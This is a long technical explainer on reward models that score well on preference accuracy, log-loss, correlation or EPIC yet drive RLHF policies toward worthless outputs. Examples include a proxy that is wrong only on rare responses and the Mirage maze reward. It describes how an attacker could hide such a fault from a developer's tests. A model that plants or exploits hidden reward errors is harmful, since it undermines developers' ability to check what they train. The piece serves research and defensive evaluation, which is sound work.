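# Constructing Reward Functions That Score Well on Standard Metrics and Produce Bad Policies

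## How reward models are scored and what it means to fool a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, most often a language model, toward goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A separate reward model is trained to predict those choices, and the language model is then trained to get high scores from it. Because all the later training depends on the reward model, developers test it first, usually by checking how often it agrees with human comparisons that were not in its training data. A reward model can pass that test and still ruin the system trained on it, and researchers have deliberately built rewards that do this.

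### Fitting the reward, then optimizing the policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, which makes it a policy in reinforcement learning terms. RLHF starts from a reference policy, which can already follow instructions. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two further steps. First, developers either fit a reward model to pairs of responses in which someone has labelled the preferred one, or download a public reward model. The labels are assumed to reflect a true reward, a function that defines what people want but that nobody can access directly. The reward model stands in for this function, so it is called a proxy reward. Second, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

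The usual way to fit a reward model comes from a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% probability, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Training fits the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

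The second step usually maximizes the following quantity:

average proxy reward − λ × KL(trained policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over responses drawn from the trained policy, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the trained policy gives the response and the probability that the reference policy gives it. It is measured in nats and is 0 when the two policies are identical. The number λ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

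### Three test scores on four responses

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, with these rewards:

| Response | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

The proxy has one fault: it puts B above A.

Preference accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Four responses make six pairs, and the proxy orders five correctly, so its accuracy is 83%. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) count each tie as half a correct answer, but there are no ties here.

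Held-out log-loss measures how much probability the reward model gives to labels it was not trained on. It is the average, over all held-out pairs, of the negative natural logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the actual label. Lower is better, and a model that gives every label a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. In the example, the five correct pairs have losses between 0.05 and 0.31, the reversed pair has a loss of 1.31, and the average is 0.37.

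Pearson correlation compares the two columns of numbers directly. Both columns have a mean of 1.5. The products of each row's two deviations from the mean sum to 4, and the squared deviations in each column sum to 5. The correlation is 4 divided by the square root of 5 × 5, which is 0.8.

Of the three metrics, only log-loss depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every proxy score by ten leaves accuracy at 83% and correlation at 0.8 but raises the log-loss to 1.67, far worse than a coin toss, because the model is now very confident about the pair it gets wrong.

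All three are in current use. *ABC-Align* (2026), which proposes a training method for reward models, reports preference accuracy on 10,000 held-out pairs as its main result and also tracks the Bradley–Terry log-loss. The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) compares 24 model configurations by pairwise accuracy, how often each ranks the preferred response above all the alternatives, and how stable its rankings are under rewording. Correlation is more common in robotics and control, where a true reward often exists as a hand-written function.

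Each of these numbers also depends on the evaluation distribution, which is where the test responses come from. A benchmark draws its pairs from a fixed outside dataset, so they are off-policy. During RLHF, the reward model scores responses that the current policy has just produced, which are on-policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the two distributions differ substantially. Training widens the difference because the optimized policy produces outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, as *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) explains. The link between test scores and the performance of trained policies can be weak. For three benchmarks, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.37 with the results of reinforcement learning.

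### What optimization does with an error

Regret is the true reward lost by following the proxy. This section states it as a share of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the same normalization. In the example, the best policy always answers A, worth 3, and the worst always answers D, worth 0. A policy that maximizes the proxy always answers B, worth 2, so its regret is (3 − 2) / (3 − 0), or 0.33.

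Real training rarely reaches the maximum, so it helps to see what happens with less optimization. The simplest optimizer is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger n means more optimization. If the reference policy gives each of the four responses a probability of one quarter, the averages are as follows.

| n | Proxy reward | True reward |
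|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.19 |
| 8 | 2.90 | 2.09 |
| 16 | 2.99 | 2.01 |

As n grows, the proxy reward rises toward 3. The true reward also rises at first, because a larger draw rarely contains only C and D. After n = 4, extra draws mainly replace A with B, and the true reward falls back toward 2. Researchers call it overoptimization when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

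Plots of overoptimization usually have KL divergence on the horizontal axis. For best-of-n, much of the literature computed it as ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is only an upper bound. With four equally likely responses and n = 4, the formula gives 0.64 nats and the exact value is 0.59. In this example, the gap grows without limit as n increases, because the formula keeps growing while the real divergence cannot exceed ln(4), or 1.39 nats, the divergence of a policy that always gives the same response. The formula is accurate when each single response is very improbable and n is not too large, which is usually true for long texts.

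Later work still follows the design of the early measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they held out a tenth for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimized GPT-3-style policies against those proxies. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward under best-of-n followed the curve d(α − βd), where α and β are fitted constants, so it rose to a peak at d = α/(2β) and then declined. Under reinforcement learning the curve was d(α − β log d). They chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

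*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and added the amount of preference data to the law. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Raising the KL budget above that logarithm gains nothing and risks overoptimization, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. Wolf and colleagues retrained the reward model on new comparisons from the current policy in four successive rounds, which reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports overoptimization in reinforcement learning, selection among finished responses, and methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward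 model.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a legal reasoning model, the proxy reward rose during training while accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 0.43. The model went from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon.

Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains that an overoptimized policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy reward does not exactly match the goal. Testing the policy on new prompts with the same reward model would therefore not reveal the problem.

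A wrong proxy does not always cause harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that if the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, all its values are off, but best-of-n still does no harm because the ranking is perfect. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the responses that optimization will pick.

### The construction problem

In ordinary overoptimization nobody chose the error. It came from limited data or a small model, and the optimizer found it. The constructions in the following sections start from the other end and choose the error deliberately. The problem can be put exactly. Fix a true reward, a reference policy and a method of optimization. Then, given a metric, an evaluation distribution and a passing threshold, find a proxy reward such that

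1. the proxy meets the threshold when someone computes the metric on the evaluation distribution, and
2. the policy that results from optimizing the proxy has high regret.

If the reward function did not have to score well, the problem would be trivial, because the true reward with its sign flipped produces a bad policy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) do not count this as reward hacking, because a flipped reward was never a reasonable proxy. A bad reward can look like a reasonable proxy if it scores well on the test.

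A reward function can score well and still produce a bad policy because the metric is an average over one distribution, while optimization favors whichever responses the proxy rates highest. In the example with four responses, if we leave the pair A–B out of the test set, the proxy ranks all five remaining pairs correctly, with a log-loss of 0.19. It still ranks B highest, and the policy that maximizes it still has a regret of 0.33. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that a test set can only show that a learned reward is accurate on the data distribution the test set came from, and optimizing the reward necessarily changes that distribution.

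Laidlaw and colleagues use a less artificial case, a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is negative total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate clearly when the autonomous cars drive roughly as people do. But a policy that optimizes average speed learns to park the autonomous cars on the highway's on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars stuck behind them never arrive. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the human-like policy to about −57,000. Human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp for good, so data from human-like driving contained almost no evidence of how well the proxy matched the true reward in that situation.

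The same paper has a theorem that shows how much room a construction has. Measure the gains in true and proxy reward over the base policy (the policy under which the correlation holds) in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ² measures the distance between the two policies, and it grows very fast when the new policy favours responses the base policy rarely gives. If the new policy always gives one response, and the base policy gives that response with probability p, then χ² equals 1/p − 1. Most people would call a proxy with r = 0.95 excellent. With that r and p = 1/2, the subtracted term is 0.31, so a modest proxy gain guarantees a true gain. With p = 1/1000, the term is 9.9, and the theorem guarantees a true gain only if the proxy gain exceeds 9.9 standard deviations. A high correlation therefore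 gives much less assurance when a policy moves far from the base policy.

It is not always possible to construct a reward function that scores well and produces a bad policy. If a reward model orders every possible pair correctly, the response it scores highest is truly the best one, and a policy that fully maximizes its score has no regret. Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances between rewards and prove that, in finite environments, regret is at most a constant times the distance. Under such a metric, a strict enough threshold rules out every bad proxy. No such theorem supports the usual test scores.

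High regret can mean that training made the policy worse. Laidlaw and colleagues count optimization as a failure if the optimized policy earns less true reward than the base policy. By this standard, optimizing the proxy without any restraint failed in all five environments they tried. In one of them, an RLHF setup, the true reward dropped from 16.4 to 9.2.

But regret also stays high when a policy fails to improve. In the four-response example, the untrained reference policy has a regret of 0.5, and a policy that training does not change keeps that regret. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen even with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. The harm then comes from slow training, since an optimizer with unlimited time would reach the best response. The construction problem therefore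 has to include the optimization method.

Some damage fits neither description. In the robot experiments of *CriticHack* (2026), task success rises during training while one specific kind of failure becomes more common. A single figure for true reward can completely hide that increase in failures.

### Reasons for building such rewards

The most obvious reason to build a reward model that scores well but produces a bad policy is to attack a developer. Developers download public reward models and buy preference data from contractors, and they check what they get with the metrics above. An attacker who wants to spoil the resulting policy therefore needs a reward model that passes those checks. Defenders who want to know whether their checks would catch such a model have to build one themselves.

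Researchers also use constructed rewards to calibrate the metrics. Skalse and colleagues tested one of their distances on several rewards they wrote by hand for a simulated task of reaching a target. The first was equivalent to the true reward, meaning that it ranked all policies identically. The second added a less important target, the third was random, and the fourth was the true reward with its sign flipped. Their estimated distances from the true reward were 0.90, 1.26, 1.38 and 1.71, which is the right order, but the equivalent reward should have been at distance 0. They attribute the error to noise that accumulates in the estimate instead of cancelling out. They could detect the error only because they knew the correct distance for that reward in advance.

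The remaining use of such rewards is in proofs. A claim that a metric guarantees good policies covers every reward that passes, so a single passing reward that produces a bad policy refutes it. Skalse and colleagues show in this way that EPIC, an earlier distance built on Pearson correlation, does not bound regret in the form they define. A much simpler argument refutes the claim for ordinary metrics, because a reward that is wrong only on responses the test almost never contains can pass on accuracy, log-loss and correlation at once.

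## A reward that is wrong only on rare responses

A small example shows exactly how well a reward can score when it is wrong only on responses that almost never appear in the test set.

Suppose the true rewards of the responses to a prompt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except for a small set B of responses whose true reward is 0. For example, B might contain every response that ends in a particular nonsense string. A random response from the evaluation distribution falls in B with probability d. The proxy reward equals the true reward outside B, but is 2 for every response in B. Let the evaluation distribution be the reference policy's output distribution, which is the most favorable choice for the test because the test pairs are then on-policy when training starts.

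The policy that maximizes the proxy always answers from B, since no other response scores above 1. It earns a true reward of 0, so its regret is 1, the highest possible. The untrained reference policy earns about 0.5.

### The test scores

If two randomly chosen responses are both outside B, the proxy orders them correctly. If exactly one is in B, which happens with probability 2d(1 − d), the proxy ranks the worthless response higher. With d = 0.001 the error rate is 0.2%, so preference accuracy is 99.8%. It would still be 99.8% if the proxy gave responses in B a score of two million, because accuracy does not depend on the size of an error.

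Correlation does depend on the size. With d = 0.001, the true reward has a variance of 0.0835, the proxy has a variance of 0.0855, and their covariance is 0.0825. The correlation is 0.0825 / √(0.0835 × 0.0855), or 0.976. A more cautious designer could give B a score of 1.01, which raises the correlation to 0.994 and leaves the optimal policy just as bad. A score of 10 would lower it to 0.65. (Errors with no upper limit cause separate trouble for KL penalties.)

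If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, the proxy's expected log-loss differs from the true reward's only on pairs with one response in B, where it is higher by 0.46 nats on average. These pairs are 0.2% of the total, so the expected loss per pair rises by about 0.001 nats, from 0.673. The average loss on a test set of 2,000 pairs varies by about 0.004 nats by chance alone.

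Noisy labels also make the fault harder to detect from accuracy. When the true rewards of two responses differ by less than 1, even the true reward would agree with only 58% of Bradley–Terry labels, and the proxy would score 0.05 percentage points lower.

| | d = 0.001 | d = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy (against the true order) | 99.8% | 99.998% |
| Correlation | 0.976 | 0.9998 |
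| Rise in expected log-loss (nats per pair) | 0.0009 | 0.000009 |
| Affected pairs expected among 2,000 | 4 | 0.04 |
| True reward of the proxy's optimal policy | 0 | 0 |

With d = 0.001, someone who read the proxy's mistakes on 2,000 pairs would probably find about four with the same nonsense ending, and might work out what was wrong. With d = 0.00001, the test has only about a 4% chance of containing any affected pairs. It would need about 150,000 pairs to have a 95% chance of including one.

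This proxy is also close to the worst possible for its correlation. With d = 0.001, a policy that puts all its probability on B has a χ² distance of 999 from the reference policy. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues bounds the loss at 1.74 standard deviations of true reward, and the actual loss is 1.73.

### How much optimization it takes to reach B

The harm depends on whether the optimizer finds responses in B. Best-of-n picks a worthless response whenever at least one of the n draws is in B, which has probability 1 − (1 − d)^n. With d = 0.001, that is 1.6% at n = 16 and 63% at n = 1,000. The average true reward peaks at 0.94 around n = 31 and falls to 0.37 at n = 1,000. The reward model is therefore very good for a developer who only uses best-of-16, but very bad for one who uses best-of-1,000.

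KL divergence is the natural measure of how far a trained policy must move from the reference policy to answer only from B. The divergence is smallest when the trained policy keeps the reference policy's proportions within B and makes each of those responses 1/d times as probable. It then equals ln(1/d), which is 6.9 nats for d = 0.001 and 11.5 nats for d = 0.00001, so making B a hundred times rarer adds only 4.6 nats. For comparison, the best-of-60,000 runs of Gao and colleagues come to about 10 nats by the usual formula.

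A KL penalty of strength λ has an exact optimal policy, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(proxy reward / λ) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. For d = 0.001 it gives these results:

| λ | KL divergence (nats) | Share of answers from B | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.4% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
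| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.7% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 8.8% | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 2.65 | 43% | 1.32 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 6.85 | 99.5% | 2.00 | 0.004 |

The change is abrupt. Training clearly helps at λ = 0.3 but destroys the policy at λ = 0.1. B reaches half of the answers at about λ = 0.19. If d is 0.00001 instead, that point moves only to about λ = 0.11, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of a response's rarity, while the reward enters through an exponential.

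### Published relatives

A worked example by Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, has the same structure on a smaller scale. Gans calls it a two-point example, though it has three possible completions:

| Completion | Reference probability | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
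| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that the preference data happened to favour. Under the reference policy, reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88, and average acceptability is 0.743. As the KL penalty weakens, the policy concentrates on completion 3, and average acceptability falls toward 0.4.

Acceptability drops below its starting value only when the penalty is very weak, though, with λ under about 0.008. Completion 3 scores only 0.02 higher than completion 1, so over a wide range of λ training mainly replaces completion 2 with completion 1, and acceptability rises to about 0.86. The example proves that RLHF can lower acceptability with a reward that correlates well, but not that it would do so at ordinary settings.

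For best-of-n there are general theorems. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a reward model by its error ε on random pairs from the reference policy, which for the proxy above is 2d(1 − d). They measure the outcome by win rate: how often the chosen response beats a fresh response from the reference policy according to the true reward. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall in win rate against any comparison policy is at most

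n × ε × ln(1/ε) + (a term for good responses that n draws are unlikely to find)

The first term grows with n because best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by at most n. An error that affects a small share of reference pairs can therefore affect up to n times that share after selection. The 1.6% at n = 16 is almost exactly 16 times 0.1%, so the construction nearly reaches this limit. By n = 1,000 the first term is far above 1 and no longer gives a useful bound.

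Sriraman and Block also prove that no selection method can do much better in the worst case. Their proof uses a set much like B, but with the error reversed. The learned reward is right everywhere except on a set A of small probability p, where the true reward is higher by 1. The error on pairs is at most p(1 − p), so a test on pairs can miss very good responses as well as terrible ones if they are rare. A method that uses only the learned reward has no information that the responses in A are better than their scores.

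Their remedy is to return a random response from the top-scoring 1/M of the draws instead of the single highest-scoring one. With M = 16 and d = 0.001, about 1.6% of that group is in B, however many responses the developer draws.

Similar results hold when the test is average squared error, which is 4d, or 0.004, for this proxy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the true reward lost by best-of-n includes a term of order √(n × squared error). They also prove that the loss is that large, up to logarithmic factors, in some cases that depend on reward errors for responses the reference policy rarely gives. They then tested an ordinary public reward model, without planting any errors, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy under best-of-n rose at first and then fell as n increased.

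Huang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a χ² penalty, which is far larger when a policy makes a rare response common. In the running example with d = 0.001, under a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1, the policy answers from B 99.5% of the time. Under their form of the χ² penalty with the same coefficient, the policy answers from B 1.4% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.84.

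### Errors on unseen prompts

A learned reward can also be wrong on whole prompts that were missing from its training data. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies this for rewards that are either 0 or 1. A learner gets prompts, several sampled responses to each, and labels showing which responses are good. It then has to pick a good response from those sampled for a new prompt.

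In their first example, every prompt has two possible responses. All the candidate rewards rate the first as good, and there is a candidate for every possible pattern of verdicts on the second across prompts. The second is actually always bad. There are infinitely many prompts, so training leaves most of them unseen, and a reward that fits the training data perfectly may still give the second response a 1 on every unseen prompt. The two responses then tie, and in the worst case the tie-break always returns the bad one. Yet a simple rule solves the task without any training data by returning the first response if it is in the sample and the second otherwise.

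In the second example, the failure does not come only from unlucky ties. Each prompt has numbered responses and its own hidden, random cutoff, and the responses up to the cutoff are good. The reference policy gives the last good response half the time and the first bad one the other half. On a new prompt, a 0-or-1 reward fixed in advance will be wrong on about half of these responses, whatever the training algorithm. But choosing the lowest-numbered response in a sample gives a good one whenever the sample contains one.

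Hanneke and colleagues conclude that learning a reward first and optimizing it afterwards cannot guarantee success, even on problems that other methods solve. But they leave open what real-valued rewards can do in general, and one that decreased as the response number rose would solve the second example. The learned rewards in these examples score well only on training prompts and do no better than chance on new ones, so they would fail a held-out test. This makes them a weaker threat than the proxy with set B, which passes on new data too.

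### Would policy gradient ever find B?

The main objection to the construction is that real RLHF may never reach B. Most RLHF uses policy gradient methods, which cannot reinforce a response that the current policy never produces. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) state this objection precisely and prove it even for training with exact gradients, where every response contributes a little to the gradient whether or not it is sampled.

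They study a single prompt with a finite set of responses. Each response has a fixed list of numbers called its feature vector. The policy multiplies these features by its trainable parameters and adds them up to get the response's logit, and the probability of the response is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Training follows the gradient of the average proxy reward continuously, with no KL penalty. A response raises its own logit at a rate of

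(its probability) × (its proxy reward − the current average) × (the squared length of its feature vector)

Some wrong scores are therefore harmless. If the proxy gave B a wrong score of 0.3, training would still push B down, because 0.3 is below the starting average of 0.5. However, training on one response also moves the logits of others with similar features, so a worthless response that closely resembles good ones can gain probability even if its own score is low.

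B's actual score of 2 is well above average, so only its small probability holds it back. Proposition 2 of Shang and colleagues covers this case. Let L be the length of the longest feature vector, and let Δ be the largest gap between proxy and true reward. Suppose the two rewards differ only on a set whose probability under the starting policy is at most

2ε / (Δ × exp(10L²T))

Then, at every moment up to time T, the policy trained on the proxy is within total variation distance ε of a policy trained on the true reward, so the probabilities the two policies assign to any set of responses differ by at most ε.

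The 10 in the exponent has two sources. The logits' rate of change is bounded, so the probability of the faulty set grows at most like exp(4L²t), where t is the elapsed training time. While that probability is small, the two gradients are nearly the same, but the small difference between them can compound at a rate of at most 6L².

The theorem requires rewards between −1 and 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the running example puts them in this range and doesn't affect training. The gap Δ is 2, so the theorem's condition becomes d ≤ ε × exp(−10L²T). If ε is 0.1, the guarantee lasts until T = 0.46/L² for d = 0.001 and until T = 0.92/L² for d = 0.00001. Extending the guarantee by another 1/L² of training time requires B to be about 22,000 times rarer.

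These times are short relative to how fast the average true reward can rise. In this setting it rises at a rate of at most L²/4, even if training uses the true reward itself. When the guarantee runs out for d = 0.001, the average has risen by at most 0.12. Going from 0.5 to 1 at the maximum rate would take T = 2/L², and the guarantee lasts that long only if d is below about 2 in ten billion.

The objection is strong when B is extremely rare. If a language model gives each token of a five-token nonsense string a probability of one in a thousand, it writes the string with probability 10⁻¹⁵, and no realistic amount of sampling would find it. The objection is much weaker for d = 0.001. A training run that samples 100,000 responses would draw about a hundred from B early on, each scoring 1.5 above average, while an ordinary response can beat the starting average by at most 0.5. The proposition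 gives only a sufficient condition, so the two policies may stay close for much longer than it guarantees.

The theorem does not cover training after time T. Another theorem in the same paper suggests what can happen eventually. If feature vectors are perpendicular with length 1, and every response except the top-scoring one gets the same low proxy reward, the top-scoring response takes over within a time proportional to 1 divided by its starting probability. In the paper this response is truly the best, but training depends only on the proxy, so a worthless response with the top score would take over in the same way. The guaranteed safe period grows only with the logarithm of 1/d, while the time limit for a takeover grows with 1/d itself. For d = 0.00001, there is a very long stretch of training in which neither theorem determines what happens. Responses that score just under 1 could also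 delay the takeover, since Shang and colleagues show that policy gradient can stall around mediocre responses, which is why they call some reward errors beneficial.

They also trained four real language models with 13 reward models and checked whether preference accuracy predicted the results better when improbable responses counted for less. It did not do so consistently, which suggests that errors on improbable responses are not the main reason why accuracy predicts poorly in ordinary cases. But as far as anyone knows, nobody tried to hide a set like B in any of those 13 reward models, for example by poisoning the training data.

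The guarantee also holds only for a starting policy under which B is rare. A developer may use a downloaded reward model on a policy that its testers never saw. Suppose B has a probability of 0.00001 under the testers' policy but 0.1 under the developer's, perhaps because the developer's model ends some of its answers with the nonsense string. Proposition 2 then gives no useful guarantee, and best-of-16 returns a worthless response 81% of the time. The developer could find the fault by testing the reward model on pairs from the new policy, where its accuracy would be 82% instead of 99.998%.

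## The Mirage maze reward and the choice of test data

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) built a reward called Mirage that, like the proxy with set B, is wrong only in a rarely visited place. They trained policies on it and measured how much performance suffered. They used Mirage to test their metric, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which measures the distance between two reward functions without training a policy on either.

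Their tasks are control problems, in which an agent acts many times in a row. At each step the agent takes an action a in state s and arrives in a new state s′. The reward function gives this transition a number, R(s, a, s′). The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with each step weighted by a discount factor γ relative to the step before. Their experiments use γ = 0.99.

### How EPIC compares two rewards

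Two reward functions can look very different and still have the same best policies. Let Φ be a function that gives each state a number, its potential. Potential shaping adds the following to the reward for each transition:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is high near a goal, the agent earns a bonus for stepping toward the goal and loses it by stepping away. Designers use shaping because frequent bonuses speed up learning. Over an episode from state s₀ to state s_T, the middle terms cancel and the shaping adds up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In an endless episode, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence this because it depends only on where the episode began, so the best policy stays the same.

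A plain correlation between the two rewards could still be low, so the first step of EPIC is to remove the shaping. It replaces each reward function with a canonical version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently. Raising Φ(s) by 1 lowers both R(s, a, s′) and R(s, A, S′) by 1, and the formula subtracts the second term, so the changes cancel. The other terms cancel Φ(s′) and any added constant.

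Drawing S and S′ independently produces some transitions that no agent could make. Wulfe and colleagues (2022) argue in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward is inaccurate on these transitions because its training data contained none, and they show that this can make EPIC ineffective.

The second step takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions and turns it into a distance:

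EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for perfectly anticorrelated ones. The square root stretches the scale near zero, so a distance of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98.

### A better-paid spot behind the wall

The maze task, PointMaze, comes from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017). A point mass must get around a wall to reach a goal. The way around is on the left in the training maze and on the right in the test maze, so a policy that repeats the path it learned in training runs into the wall.

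The Mirage reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, the "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the goal. This spot is far from the agent, on the opposite side of the wall, and not on the best path to the goal. Gleave and colleagues say they designed Mirage explicitly to break EPIC and the two simpler metrics they compared it with.

They also tested four learned rewards. They fitted one by regression on true reward values and one to preferences between short stretches of behaviour. The other two came from AIRL, Fu and colleagues' method for inferring a reward from expert demonstrations. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward on data from a policy that acts at random, an expert policy, and a mixture of the two. They then trained policies from scratch on each reward, with nine random seeds, and scored them with the true reward.

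| Reward | EPIC distance, random data | Expert data | Mixed data | True return, training maze | True return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
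| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Distances are in thousandths, and returns closer to zero are better. The true reward's distance from itself is slightly above zero because EPIC estimates its averages from samples.

On random data, Mirage is closer to the true reward than any learned reward is. Its distance of 0.0170 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9994, compared with 0.997 for the regression reward and 0.991 for the preference reward. Someone who used this test to choose a reward would pick Mirage and get a policy with a return of −30.4, compared with about −5.5 for either of the other two. The Mirage policies presumably go to the mirage state and stay there.

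On expert data, Mirage's distance is 0.05, the same as the true reward's distance from itself. The test therefore can't tell the two apart.

The random data give one warning sign, a wide 95% confidence interval for Mirage's distance, from 3.49 to 35.2. For the four learned rewards, the interval extends less than 1% either side of the mean. Mirage's interval is wide because the estimate depends on how many of a few rare transitions are in the sample, and a tester who saw it would have a reason to look for those transitions. Expert data give no such warning, since Mirage's interval is then only 0.02 to 0.09.

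### Why the distance jumps on mixed data

Gleave and colleagues made the mixed data by having an agent switch between random and expert behaviour with a probability of 5% at each step, so each stretch lasts about 20 steps on average. The expert stretches often take the agent around the wall, which random movement rarely does. The random stretches then take it off the direct path, and some pass near the mirage state.

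A rough calculation shows how much the choice of test data can matter. Ignore the shaping step, and suppose that Mirage's bonus is five times the standard deviation of the true reward and is unrelated to it. The distance is then 0.018 if 1 in 20,000 transitions earns the bonus, and 0.40 if 1 in 20 does. These shares are invented, but they roughly reproduce the measured distances of 0.017 and 0.397 with no change in either reward function.

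Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately strange sets of test data, and Mirage was the closest reward in all of them:

| Test data | Mirage | Next closest reward |
|---|---|---|
| States and actions from random behaviour, recombined at random | 42.4 | 128 |
| States drawn from a normal distribution | 0.06 | 398 |
| Random behaviour inside a small square without the goal | 0.03 | 463 |
| A policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal | 0.05 | 206 |

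Broad data aren't enough on their own. The normally distributed states are very broad, but most of their transitions are physically impossible and almost none are near the mirage. In conference slides, Gleave and colleagues warn that data that are too narrow make rewards look too similar, and data that are too broad make them look too different. They recommend covering the plausible transitions broadly, which the mixture did well here. But they knew where the mirage was. A designer who expected the test data to mix random and expert behaviour could put the mirage in a corner that neither reaches.

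### The regret bound and its coverage constant

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance does guarantee a good policy if the test data meet a condition. For finite sets of states and actions, the true return lost by following the proxy's optimal policy is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖₂ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. The constant K must be large enough that, at every time step, no transition is more than K times as probable under the optimal policy for either the true reward or the proxy as it is in the test data. If either optimal policy uses a transition that the test data never contain, no K is large enough and the theorem guarantees nothing.

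With γ = 0.99, the bound is 1,600 × K × ‖R‖₂ × distance. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the returns of two policies can't differ by more than 200. So when ‖R‖₂ is 1, the bound is informative only if K times the distance is below 0.125. At Mirage's distance of 0.017, K would have to be below about 7.4. But a policy that stays at the mirage repeats the same few transitions forever. If those are 1 in 20,000 of the test transitions, and the policy settles on just one of them, K is at least 20,000. Mirage therefore does not contradict the theorem. (The real maze is continuous, and for that case Gleave and colleagues prove a similar bound in which another measure of the gap between distributions replaces K.)

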